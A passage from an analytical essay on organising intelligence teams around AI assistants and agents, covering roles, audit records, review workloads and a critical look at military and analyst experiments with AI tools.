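| One analyst with an assistant | The analyst | The analyst, then the usual reviewers | A supervisor |
| One analyst with several models | The analyst, who puts the same question to each model | The models criticise each other's drafts and the analyst decides | The analyst or a supervisor |
| A small cell with specialist agents | A person sets the main task and agents may divide it further | People who check sources and look for counter-arguments | A releasing officer |
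| A network of self-directed teams | Each team, within a shared strategy | Each team | Each team, usually without asking a superior |

### One analyst with one model or several

Adding a single assistant changes a team's organisation the least. The CIA could add its planned "coworkers" and keep its existing chain of review. The weakness of the plan Defense One reported is that the same assistant would both help write a draft and check it. Software can easily find a paragraph that cites no source or a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood. But an assistant that misread an intercept while drafting may well misread it again while checking, so a person still has to read the intercept.

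A second model might catch the mistake. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Analysis Prototype*, Keenan, a retired analyst who served at NATO and the Pentagon, describes a method built from publicly available tools with no budget. One model structures an argument, another suggests rival hypotheses and a third examines the language. The models never communicate directly. The analyst carries drafts and criticisms between them, and keeps control of the chronology, the credibility of sources and the final judgement, because the models lose track of dates and confuse inference with fact. Keenan claims that one experienced person can match the breadth and rigour of a staffed cell this way, but gives no test results.

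The extra models help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misjudges the brigade's purpose 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. If half of each model's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as a planted report that misleads all of them, all three will be wrong about once in 20 cases. Shared causes are likely here because the models read the same reports and share much of their training text. Disagreement between the models is therefore a good reason to look again, but their agreement should add little to the analyst's confidence. The analyst could learn more by giving the models different evidence, such as only the imagery to one and only the intercepts to another.

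### A small cell that supervises agents

In the CIA's longer-term plan, officers manage teams of AI agents that the agency treats as an "autonomous mission partner". For the brigade, a cell of four or five people might have one agent count vehicles, a second translate and summarise intercepts, a third look for signs of an exercise, and a fourth draft the report. The people would do less of the reading and spend more time checking what one agent passes to another. For example, if the first agent counts a bus as a bridge-layer, the fourth may include the bridge-layer in the report as fact.

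Military headquarters face the same design problem on a larger scale. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) argues that the US staff system, which dates back some 200 years to Napoleon, is too slow and too easy for China to disrupt. Jensen and Strohmeyer tested three smaller designs, which they call Networked, Relational and Adaptive, against scenarios of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile campaign against it and a landing. They judged the Adaptive staff the most effective and resilient. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) explains that agents and people in this design work in continuous feedback loops, correcting each other.

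Jensen and Strohmeyer still want people who can verify the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military. The ranking may still be right, but an army should want people with less at stake to repeat the study.

#### How small can a headquarters be?

Richards and Arrington propose using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and answers for it. Intelligence would change early, because they expect most of the savings in synthesising reports and maintaining running estimates. Fewer officers would remain, but each would have more expertise. They want the Pentagon to test this in one headquarters before it changes the rest.

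Their evidence includes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced workable plans much faster than human planners. They note that the vendor had first cleaned the spreadsheets and put the data into a consistent form. In a working headquarters, somebody would have to do this every day, so some of the staff the software appears to save would be needed as data managers.

A small staff is also easier to disperse and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also describes pressure to spread command posts out so that more survive. Richards and Arrington themselves raise the objection that spare people help a headquarters keep working when it loses a network link or a section chief.

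Redundancy can greatly reduce the risk of a gap in a team's expertise. Suppose an intelligence section needs four specialisms, and each person has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable on a given day. With twelve people, three to a specialism, the chance that at least one specialism is uncovered is about 0.4 percent. With four people, one to each, it is 34 percent.

That calculation treats the losses as independent, as illness and exhaustion mostly are. A missile that hits the tent may kill all twelve people at once, and a small staff spread over several places is safer from that than a large one in a single place. Cross-training helps when a specialist is missing. If two of the four people could cover each specialism, the chance of a gap would fall from 34 percent to a few percent. If jamming cuts the network, the remaining officers would have to work without the agents, so they must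 also be able to produce a slower estimate by hand, a skill they may lose if they never practise it.

### Should analysts delegate the analysis itself?

A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence itself as a form of delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service.

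The same reasoning can support delegation from the analyst to a machine. The analyst cannot read ten thousand reports about the brigade, just as the commander cannot watch the riverbank. Commanders have also never needed to know how to read a radar image to use an expert's interpretation of it. Similarly, an analyst might rely on a machine without being able to repeat its work.

The analogy has limits because delegation normally involves more than assigning tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and intent and some way to establish trust. A commander has most of this with an intelligence service. Its analysts work to written standards, and the commander can question them or complain to their superiors. An analyst can give an AI agent authority to search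 a database or write a draft, but nobody can call the agent before an inquiry. The analyst or someone above them remains accountable, and so needs a way to judge the agent's work.

Pfaff (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, arguing that sense-making is the core of an analyst's work. On this view, an analyst who delegates sense-making is no longer doing the job. Pfaff counts forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent as parts of sense-making.

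Pfaff also writes that AI cannot think, and points out that a language model will answer "no" when asked whether it can generate new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself may only repeat what it learned in training. But the main objection holds even if a machine reasons well, because an analyst who has formed no view of the brigade has nothing to compare with the machine's explanation. A team can meet much of this objection by having the analyst write down a first estimate and the reasons for it before opening the machine's version.

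#### Tradecraft as software

Some proposals would change the methods of analysis as well as who carries them out. In *Agile Analysis*, William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, proposed a team that borrowed from start-up companies. All-source analysts and collection experts would work with data engineers and software developers to produce finished intelligence in seven steps. His more recent *Software-Defined Intelligence* offers a broader idea of tradecraft, with six forms and a set of investments and policy changes to support them. He warns that without such change, US intelligence could become obsolete before it notices.

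The term "software-defined" comes from engineering. A software-defined radio does in code what older radios did with fixed circuits, so its owner can change how it works without buying a new one. A list of attack indicators could work similarly. If the enemy began to hide its bridging equipment, the team could change the rule for detecting it, test the new version on old cases and share it with other teams the same afternoon.

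A bad rule spreads just as quickly as a good one. If a shared rule counts missing bridging equipment as evidence against an attack, it will mislead every team that uses it, whereas ten analysts considering the missing equipment separately will probably make different mistakes, and some will notice the camouflage. But a mistake in code is easier to correct once someone finds it, because the team can fix the rule and rerun it on old reports to see which conclusions change. For this to work, someone must be responsible for each rule and keep its earlier versions.

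### Emergent Intelligence

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, propose the most ambitious design, which would replace the intelligence cycle with a network of human-AI teams that collect, analyse and disseminate at the same time. They acknowledge that the plan depends on substantial advances in AI. One of the three is a retired CIA officer who led an office in the agency's digital innovation directorate, and the other two are strategists there, but the essay gives their own views rather than the CIA's.

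They expect the change to come in three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive tasks and processes data, while officers switch from doing that work to supervising it and checking the results. Much of this is already happening. In the second, AI becomes an "active collaborator" that combines many kinds of source, and officers guide its hypotheses. The CIA's AI coworkers would be an early version. In the third, AI becomes a strategic partner that monitors world events, develops strategies and helps officers create influence operations, which try to change how an adversary behaves. People concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

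The organisation follows the "Team of Teams" approach of the US general Stanley McChrystal, which favours decentralised decisions over a rigid hierarchy. Each team can act within its mission without asking superiors for approval. For the brigade, this means a team watching the river could get an answer directly from a team watching the enemy's railways, which could save hours of waiting for two headquarters to approve the request.

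Some features of the plan fit badly with the idea that people are in charge. AI systems would manage the flow of information between teams and so determine what each team knows. The network as a whole might then behave like a minotaur, even if every team in it were a centaur. In the third phase, AI also "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries, although people are supposed to make the final decisions. Grunspan and colleagues do not explain which decisions count as final or say who would release a team's assessment.

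In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps" in what the agencies know, which creates a smaller but more immediate problem. If cloud hid the fuel depot for four days, a model's estimate of how much fuel was there might be useful, but under Directive 203 it would need a permanent label marking it as an assumption. Without the label, another team could receive the estimate through the network and cite it as an observation.

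#### Assessing events and trying to change them

The best-known criticism of the third phase is Russo's *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (2026). Russo accepts that AI could improve sourcing, clarify uncertainty and test assumptions, but argues that the plan blurs the distinction between analysis and advocacy. Under US guidance on objectivity, intelligence agencies should inform decisions without recommending policy, and Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their work for advocacy. Russo fears that if agencies redefine intelligence as a means of intervention, they will lose the analytic integrity they want to protect.

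Covert operations need good analysis, and the CIA has long done both, but this supports cooperation between two teams more than it supports merging them. Suppose a single team does both jobs and tries to delay the attack across the river by spreading a rumour that the defenders have laid new minefields. If the brigade stays where it is, the team has to judge whether the rumour worked or the brigade was only on exercise, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the first answer. The rumour may also come back in an intercept, where software could count it as fresh evidence about the minefields.

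An agency could separate these jobs and still keep much of the network's speed. One team would assess the brigade, and another, with its own legal authority, would try to influence it. The assessing team would need to know about any false stories in circulation to discount them, but it would not take credit when they worked.

### The people a working team needs

Whichever design an agency chooses, a team needs people to fill at least five roles. The first is a task-setter, who turns the commander's question into instructions and decides what each agent may do. For the brigade, this person might let an agent search the intercept database for three days but not request a satellite pass. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes enforcing such limits with a digital credential that ties each agent to a responsible person. The agent's permissions would expire at a set time, or earlier if that person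 revoked them.

A source checker opens the original material behind the most important claims. If the draft mentions bridging equipment at the river, the checker looks at the photograph, then finds out whether a second report of the equipment has a separate origin or repeats the first. The challenger argues against the conclusion. They might build the best case for the exercise explanation, using reports that the agents ranked low. A model can help, but a challenger who uses only the drafting model's search results will tend to miss the same things.

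The releasing officer decides whether the report is good enough for its purpose and signs it. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If an agency permits this for routine products, it should still name the officer who approved that category and can stop it.

Finally, a data and model maintainer keeps the sources in order, tests new versions of the models and tells the analysts what has changed. This job has a large influence on the assessments, though it can look like technical support. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that greater autonomy moves human authority to the earlier stages of design and authorisation, and spreads it among designers, commanders and operators. For example, a maintainer who tells the search agent to ignore reports with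 a source grade below C affects every later assessment, perhaps without any analyst knowing. The job is likely to grow. After the dispute with Anthropic, the CIA's deputy director said the agency wanted several suppliers, which would give maintainers more models to compare.

Fewer than five people can fill the five roles. In a small cell, the task-setter could also release the report, and one maintainer could serve several cells. The challenger should not be the person who wrote the first estimate, and the source checker's deadline should leave enough time for a proper check. One analyst with an assistant has to fill nearly all the roles, so this arrangement suits a background note on an army's fuel trucks much better than a warning of war.

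### What should the team record?

The team needs to record its reasons whenever it changes an estimate. The commander may ask about the change days later, and by then even an honest analyst will remember the reasoning as tidier than it was.

The record should first list every report that the draft cites, the searches that found those reports, and the reports that the agents retrieved but did not use. It should also include the prompts, the agents' standing instructions and the version of each model, since the same question may produce a different answer after an update. It should then show each change to the draft, who or what made it, and why. If an analyst replaced "likely" with "very likely" after reading an intercept at 14:20, the entry should identify the intercept.

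The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who are building such a system, would make this record the main product and treat the finished report as only one view of it. Each piece of information would carry its source, the software action that found it and every decision an analyst made about it. Analysts would also record their judgements in a fixed form and never revise them, so that the team could later score its original estimates. The practitioners claim only that such a system would make accuracy measurable, and they admit that they don't yet have a long track record with it.

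They also warn against accepting a model's explanation of its own reasoning as part of this evidence. A model's account of why it predicts an attack may be fluent without describing how it reached that prediction. The team can keep the explanation as an argument to test, but for the audit it should rely on the software's logs of which files the agent opened, in what order, and what text it produced.

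A second record covers the division of work. *HAIF* (2026), a general framework for teams of people and AI agents, calls it a delegation registry. The registry lists what the team has delegated, how much autonomy each agent has, the reasons, and how well the agent has performed. Under the framework, teams should also make it easy and unembarrassing to return a task to a person, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to delegate more and seldom take tasks back.

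These records are sensitive too, because a file of prompts shows what the commander is worried about and a list of rejected reports may reveal secret sources. The team will have to protect the records at least as carefully as the report, and may be able to show some readers only part of them.

### How many reports can people check?

According to The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, the limit on most intelligence work is now how much information people can prioritise, interpret and act on in time, rather than how much they can collect. Agents that write quickly make this worse, because someone has to read every draft.

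Suppose a cell's agents draft 60 reports an hour and a proper check takes six minutes. Each hour of drafting then creates 360 minutes of checking, enough to occupy six reviewers who do nothing else. If breaks, handovers and phone calls take up a fifth of their time, the cell needs eight. Six minutes is also tight, because it allows two minutes per source for a report with three sources and only thirty seconds per source for a report with twelve.

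If the cell has only two reviewers, they can check 20 reports an hour, so the queue grows by 40 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 320 reports are waiting, which would take both reviewers another 16 hours to check. If they take reports in order of arrival, a warning that an agent writes three hours into the shift will wait six hours for a check. If they try to keep up, they have two minutes for each report, which is enough to notice clumsy wording but rarely enough to open the sources.

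The cell could check a random sample, check the riskiest drafts first, or make the agents write less. To compare these options, suppose 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error and a six-minute check always finds it. A shift then produces 480 drafts, 24 with a serious error, and the two reviewers can check 160 of the 480.

| Policy with two reviewers | Reports released | Serious errors released | Main cost |
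|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every draft until someone checks it | 160 | 0 | 320 drafts are still waiting |
| Check a random third and release the rest | 480 | About 16 | Readers cannot tell which reports are wrong |
| Check the riskiest third and release the rest | 480 | About 5, if that third contains 80 percent of the errors | The result depends on the ranking |
| Limit the agents to 20 drafts an hour | 160 | 0 | The agents leave 320 reports unwritten |

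Checking a random sample of drafts stops few errors, but it gives a good estimate of how common they are. If the reviewers find eight errors in 160 drafts, the true rate probably lies between about 3 and 10 percent. The cell can use that estimate to decide whether a type of report is safe to release without an individual check. Sampling would suit routine vehicle counts, where one mistake does little harm and a rising error rate gives early warning of a problem with a model.

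Ranking drafts by risk lets the same staff stop more errors, provided that the ranking works. It is safer to rank them by the consequences of an error than by the model's confidence, because checking the least confident drafts first leaves the model's confident mistakes until last. A report that will be used for targeting should rank at the top even if the model gives it a confidence score of 0.99. Reviewers should also check a few low-ranked reports. Four such checks an hour show little about the ranking in one shift, but they add up to 960 over thirty shifts. Those checks would find about 48 serious errors if the ranking were worthless, and far fewer if it worked.

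Limiting the agents' output may lose less than it appears to. A commander who received 60 reports an hour would have one minute for each, and ten of them might concern the same brigade. The agents could combine those ten into one report, which a reviewer could check properly. The limit would still require the task-setter to choose which 20 reports the agents write, and a bad choice could leave out an important one. If drafts were held in a queue instead, their order of arrival would determine which were reviewed first.

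For written assessments like the one about the brigade, a limit is therefore the best starting point. A crew may need an urgent threat warning within seconds, so for these the team should test the software beforehand, release the warnings automatically and check a sample afterwards. Better tools could also raise the limit. If software confirmed that every citation existed and every number matched its source, and this cut the human check to three minutes, two reviewers could handle 40 reports an hour. *HAIF* recommends that teams plan review time as part of their workload and record how long checks take and how often reviewers accept something false. The second figure matters because reviewers miss errors. Even with six reviewers, a cell whose checks caught only 80 percent of the serious errors would release about five of them in every shift.

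## What have experiments with analysts and staffs found?

Few experiments have tested whether intelligence analysts do better work with AI than without it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on intelligence from public sources, found no study that measured whether AI support made decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated. Armed forces have run more trials with planning staffs, but most lacked a control group or a neutral scorer. The best evidence about analysts comes from one small experiment in Germany.

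### Fifty articles in thirty minutes

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university. They randomly assigned them to work with or without AI and later excluded one for technical reasons, leaving 14 with AI and 15 without.

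The task concerned the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. Each soldier had 50 news articles and had to brief a commander on what had happened. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not pick out the useful ones.

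Both groups used the same program, deepCOM. The AI group could type a whole question and get an answer with its sources, read automatic summaries, and see the names of people, places and organisations highlighted. The control group had a keyword search and the first few words of each paragraph. The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering questions and citing a source for each answer, then five minutes rating how likely various claims were and how confident they felt. Nitzl and colleagues built the answer key from the responses of seven experienced military analysts, who did the same task with the control group's tools and no time limit.

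| Questions | Average score with AI | Average score without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Task 1 (short factual answers) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Task 3 (short factual answers) | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| Task 4 (longer factual answers) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| Task 6, first part (longer factual answers) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| Task 2 (arguments) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
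| Task 5 (arguments) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| Task 6, second part (arguments) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. Overall, the AI group scored 59 percent higher, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But the groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so the true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

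Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI helped mainly with questions that have a direct, factual answer, and that the benefit shrank as questions became more complex. Their scores support the first claim better than the second. On task 5 and the second part of task 6, the AI group's average was about 70 percent higher, but 29 people were too few to show whether the gap was real. Those tasks also came late in the 25 minutes, when both groups were running out of time, so the low scores may be due as much to lack of time as to the difficulty of the questions. Task 2 is better evidence of a limit to the AI's benefit, because it came early and the AI group scored only 14 percent higher on it, but it is only one task.

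The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', differing from the experts' average by 0.85 standard deviations, against 1.04 for the control group (p = 0.047). For example, almost all the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the control group's average rating was "unlikely". This comparison measures agreement with seven experts rather than accuracy, so a soldier who shared the experts' mistakes would have scored well.

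The AI group gave better answers than the other group but was about equally confident. Both groups were less confident than the experts, who averaged 2.38 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.02 for the soldiers. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything. If so, the AI group was sensible not to be more confident, because its answers were still based on a partial reading. The three-point scale could also have missed a small difference between the groups.

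#### The two trick questions

Two of the questions had no positive answer in the articles. The right answer was "none" to the question of which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and "nothing" to the question of what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer.

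This failure matters a great deal in warning intelligence. An analyst who asks such a search for reports of bridging equipment near the armoured brigade may get a report about a civilian ferry, when the most important fact is that no report mentions any bridging equipment. Some soldiers must have rejected or ignored the machine's answer to a trick question, because the AI group outscored the control group on 20 of the 21 questions, and those 20 must include at least one trick question.

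#### Did the AI save time?

The German experiment measured how much AI improved soldiers' answers in a fixed half-hour, which is useful to know because commanders set deadlines. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI may also have saved time, because the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the AI group took 30 minutes. The comparison cannot show this, because the experimenters stopped both the AI group and the control group at 30 minutes. By the same reasoning, the control group's keyword search also saved more than three hours. The experts had no deadline, and their fuller answers set the standard for everyone else. To measure time saved, experimenters would have to let both groups work until they reached the same standard and compare how long they took.

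Nobody scored deepCOM's answers against the experts' key, so it is unclear whether the soldiers improved on the machine's answers or mostly passed them on. Sascha Krstanovic, one of the four authors, works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the article declares no commercial conflict of interest. The participants were students aged 20 to 33. Experienced analysts may already search well by keyword and have less to gain, although Nitzl and colleagues expect them to see even more value in the tools.

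### Two officers against fourteen

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Skyler Kepley, describes a trial at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth in which two students with AI agents did the work of a whole staff. The task was mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require, what forces and time it has, and what the enemy can do. Fourteen students used the usual method with minimal help from AI. The other two built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, using models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

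One agent read the orders and doctrine and wrote running estimates for each section of the staff. A second handled intelligence, including the terrain, the enemy's likely layout, the targets that mattered most to the enemy, and a collection plan. A third combined their work into a mission statement and criteria for comparing plans, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing. The fourth saw only the other agents' output, not the original orders, so it could not detect earlier errors.

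The human staff took about five hours to do the analysis and make the slides. The pair took two hours and spent half of that time setting up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the staff put in 70 hours of labour and the pair put in four, so the saving in labour is larger than the saving in time. But the two hours do not appear to include a thorough check of what the agents wrote, and an officer could easily need several more to verify a full briefing against the orders.

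Weist and Kepley report that the AI briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the human one, where 100 percent means an exact match. The figure was 90 percent when slides that relied on graphics were excluded, and only 30 percent for the intelligence products. They do not name a rater, give a scoring guide or indicate that the rating was blind. Both had an interest in the method, and one taught at the college while the other studied there.

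Another problem is that the scale gives full marks for an exact match with the students' work, even if the agents have copied a mistake. It also counts an improvement as a difference, and Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'.

The agents scored 30 percent for intelligence, losing most of the marks because of missing graphics. The intelligence agent described obstacles and enemy positions accurately in words but could not draw the maps that a commander expects, so the score is a limited measure of how well the agents understood the enemy. Comparing each team's view of the enemy with what the enemy later did in the scenario would have been a more useful test, but Weist and Kepley do not do this. The briefing also lacked a risk assessment, which they attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions. A human staff given the same incomplete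 instructions would probably have noticed that a standard item was missing.

### The Air Force's DASH sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools, and officers then worked through simulated battles. The experiments tested planning rather than intelligence analysis, but they are relevant to intelligence because the same kind of software now turns intelligence into options for commanders, and because they produced some of the most striking results in favour of machines.

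In the first sprint, American and Canadian officers fought one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and tripled the number of valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. The experiment tested people and machines together, but the same staff always used the AI second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Half of the staff could have used the AI first to separate the two effects.

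The second sprint, in July, involved choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but its figures are for the tools alone. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department described the tools' accuracy as "on par" with that of people.

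The general who briefed reporters that September was more cautious. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the ten would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example in which the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy. Both accounts can be true, since people under pressure also produce many unworkable plans. But at the same error rate, a commander who receives more plans also receives more bad ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 70 percent were valid, as with one of the algorithms, 90 of the 300 would be bad, and each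 would look much like the good ones.

#### The 97 percent and the 48 percent

The third sprint, held in September with American, Canadian and British officers, produced the best-known result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those that people wrote. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

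The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools. Six companies and one Air Force team took part, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools, so the comparison is between the best machine and a typical human. That is reasonable for a buyer who can choose the best product, but it does not show how AI planning tools perform in general.

Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the winning company had converted all of it into a form its software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The officers had to read and remember the same pages, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered some details. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap would remain if the officers had also had a clean lookup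 table.

The organisers had deliberately taken the officers outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had an hour, and the organisers kept them under stress. Such conditions occur in war, and software that stays reliable in them is valuable. But the 48 percent score came from tired people doing an unfamiliar job, so it is not a good measure of what a trained staff can do.

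The third sprint mostly left out weather, which was the source of the best-documented error in the second. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The tools may therefore have had little chance to repeat the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

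Officers worked with the tools during the third sprint, and one of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. But the Air Force's published results include no score for plans that officers and software produced together. The 97 percent is for machine recommendations, and the 48 percent is for people working without them. The results therefore don't show whether officers would have caught the 3 percent of machine plans that were bad, or replaced good ones with worse ideas of their own.

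### Choosing the enemy's plan

A classroom trial at the Army staff college came much closer to the question about the brigade on the river. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), published in the Army's *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin*, describes a student group that had no intelligence officer and had to decide which of five plans an enemy was following. The article opens with Kasparov's conclusion from freestyle chess, and Noll and McConnell put most of their effort into designing the process.

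The group used a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. They gave it the scenario documents, examples of standard intelligence products, and rules, including to cite its sources and to ask when information was missing or contradictory. They then gave it 40 messages about the enemy, one at a time. After each message, Claude wrote a report on how it fitted the earlier ones and which plan it supported. About every ten messages, Claude also produced a spreadsheet for the students to debate.

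After the fortieth message, Claude put the chance that the enemy was trying to envelop the defenders at 60 to 65 percent, and the chance of a serious attack along a second route at 30 to 35 percent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment on that second route. They could have told it to change the weighting, but they let it continue and treated its assessment as a standing second view, which kept the disagreement visible. Claude's final report did list the heavy bridging equipment as a reason to take the second route seriously, and suggested that the enemy might be ready to exploit success on either route.

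This is a sensible way to work, but the trial provides almost no evidence that it leads to better judgements. There was no group without AI and no scoring, and Noll and McConnell do not say which plan the enemy was following. Even knowing the plan would not show whether Claude or the students had weighed the bridges correctly, because if Claude's 60 to 65 percent was well calibrated, its favoured plan would still be wrong in more than a third of such cases. Noll and McConnell also believe that arguing with the AI improved the students' critical thinking, but they did not measure this. Staff colleges run exercises like this every year with several groups at once, so they could give the AI to half of the groups and score everyone's probabilities against the enemy's actual plan.

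### How people used the tools

Some trials produced no scores but show how people use a language model. The US Marine Corps' staff college gave one to a small number of students in four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports, from surveys and the vendor's usage data, that the students used the model mostly at the start, during mission analysis, and less as the plan took shape. They often preferred to ask each other.

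Students were also more willing to use the model outside their own speciality. An artillery officer assigned to plan logistics was eager to consult it, but students working in their own field tended to find its answers redundant. This makes sense for each student, because a novice gains more from general knowledge than an expert does, but it means that people rely on the model most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. Both Army trials carried the same risk, since Weist and Kepley wanted agents to fill gaps in expertise, with intelligence as their main example, and Noll's group used Claude because it had no intelligence officer. A cell that uses AI in place of a missing imagery specialist will have nobody to notice when the AI mislabels a bridge-layer.

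A brigade staff from the 101st Airborne Division used a language model to draft orders during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its captains describe the results in an article for the Modern War Institute. The staff talked through a defensive plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed them, and a language model turned the transcript into a draft order half an hour later. The staff produced three full orders in about 23 hours each. The captains consider this much faster than most brigades manage, but no other brigade did the same exercise without AI for comparison.

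The drafts contained the wrong names for units, boundaries in the wrong sequence, plausible control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything. The captains can list only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it is not known how many got through. Their staff used the AI to raise awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early, rather than to invent courses of action. This is one of the safer uses, because a bad question takes up a minute or two of the staff's time.

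In the German experiment, by contrast, obvious errors led soldiers to drop a weak tool. Three had meant to use the names deepCOM highlighted to find relevant articles, but gave up when it labelled people as places. Nobody could have dismissed the Fort Polk drafts as quickly, because they read well and followed the correct format. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes wargames at the US Army War College that also bear on how far staffs trust such output.

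### Studies of working analysts

Most of these trials used students. A newer study, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), recruited 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024, though it tested training rather than teamwork with AI. Each analyst tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones in a set of 40 images before a half-hour lesson and another set of 40 after it. Half the analysts saw one set first and half saw the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the result.

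After the lesson, the analysts' accuracy rose from 72 percent to 81 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points with a plausible range of about 3 to 15. Most of the gain came from analysts correctly accepting more real photographs. This is encouraging because several earlier courses had made people suspicious of everything, and an analyst who rejects a real photograph of the brigade may miss the attack. However, every analyst took the lesson between the two rounds, so there was no untrained group for comparison and practice may explain part of the gain. The analysts also still misjudged nearly one image in five, even with unlimited time, so a source checker in a centaur team who relies on eyesight alone will pass some fakes.

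The nearest example of a randomised trial of professionals working with a modern AI agent comes from computer security. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort suspicious emails reported by staff. The agent puts the emails in order and explains its verdict on each. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate.

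Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The larger number also partly reflects the order of the queue, because an analyst who opens the most suspicious emails first will find more per minute without judging any of them better. The 77 percent figure comes closer to measuring judgement. If it is a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, the control group was right at most about 56 percent of the time, so the agent was helping people with a task they found hard. Triaging incoming intelligence reports is similar work, although a security team can more easily find out whether its verdict was right.

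### Which results will outlast the tools?

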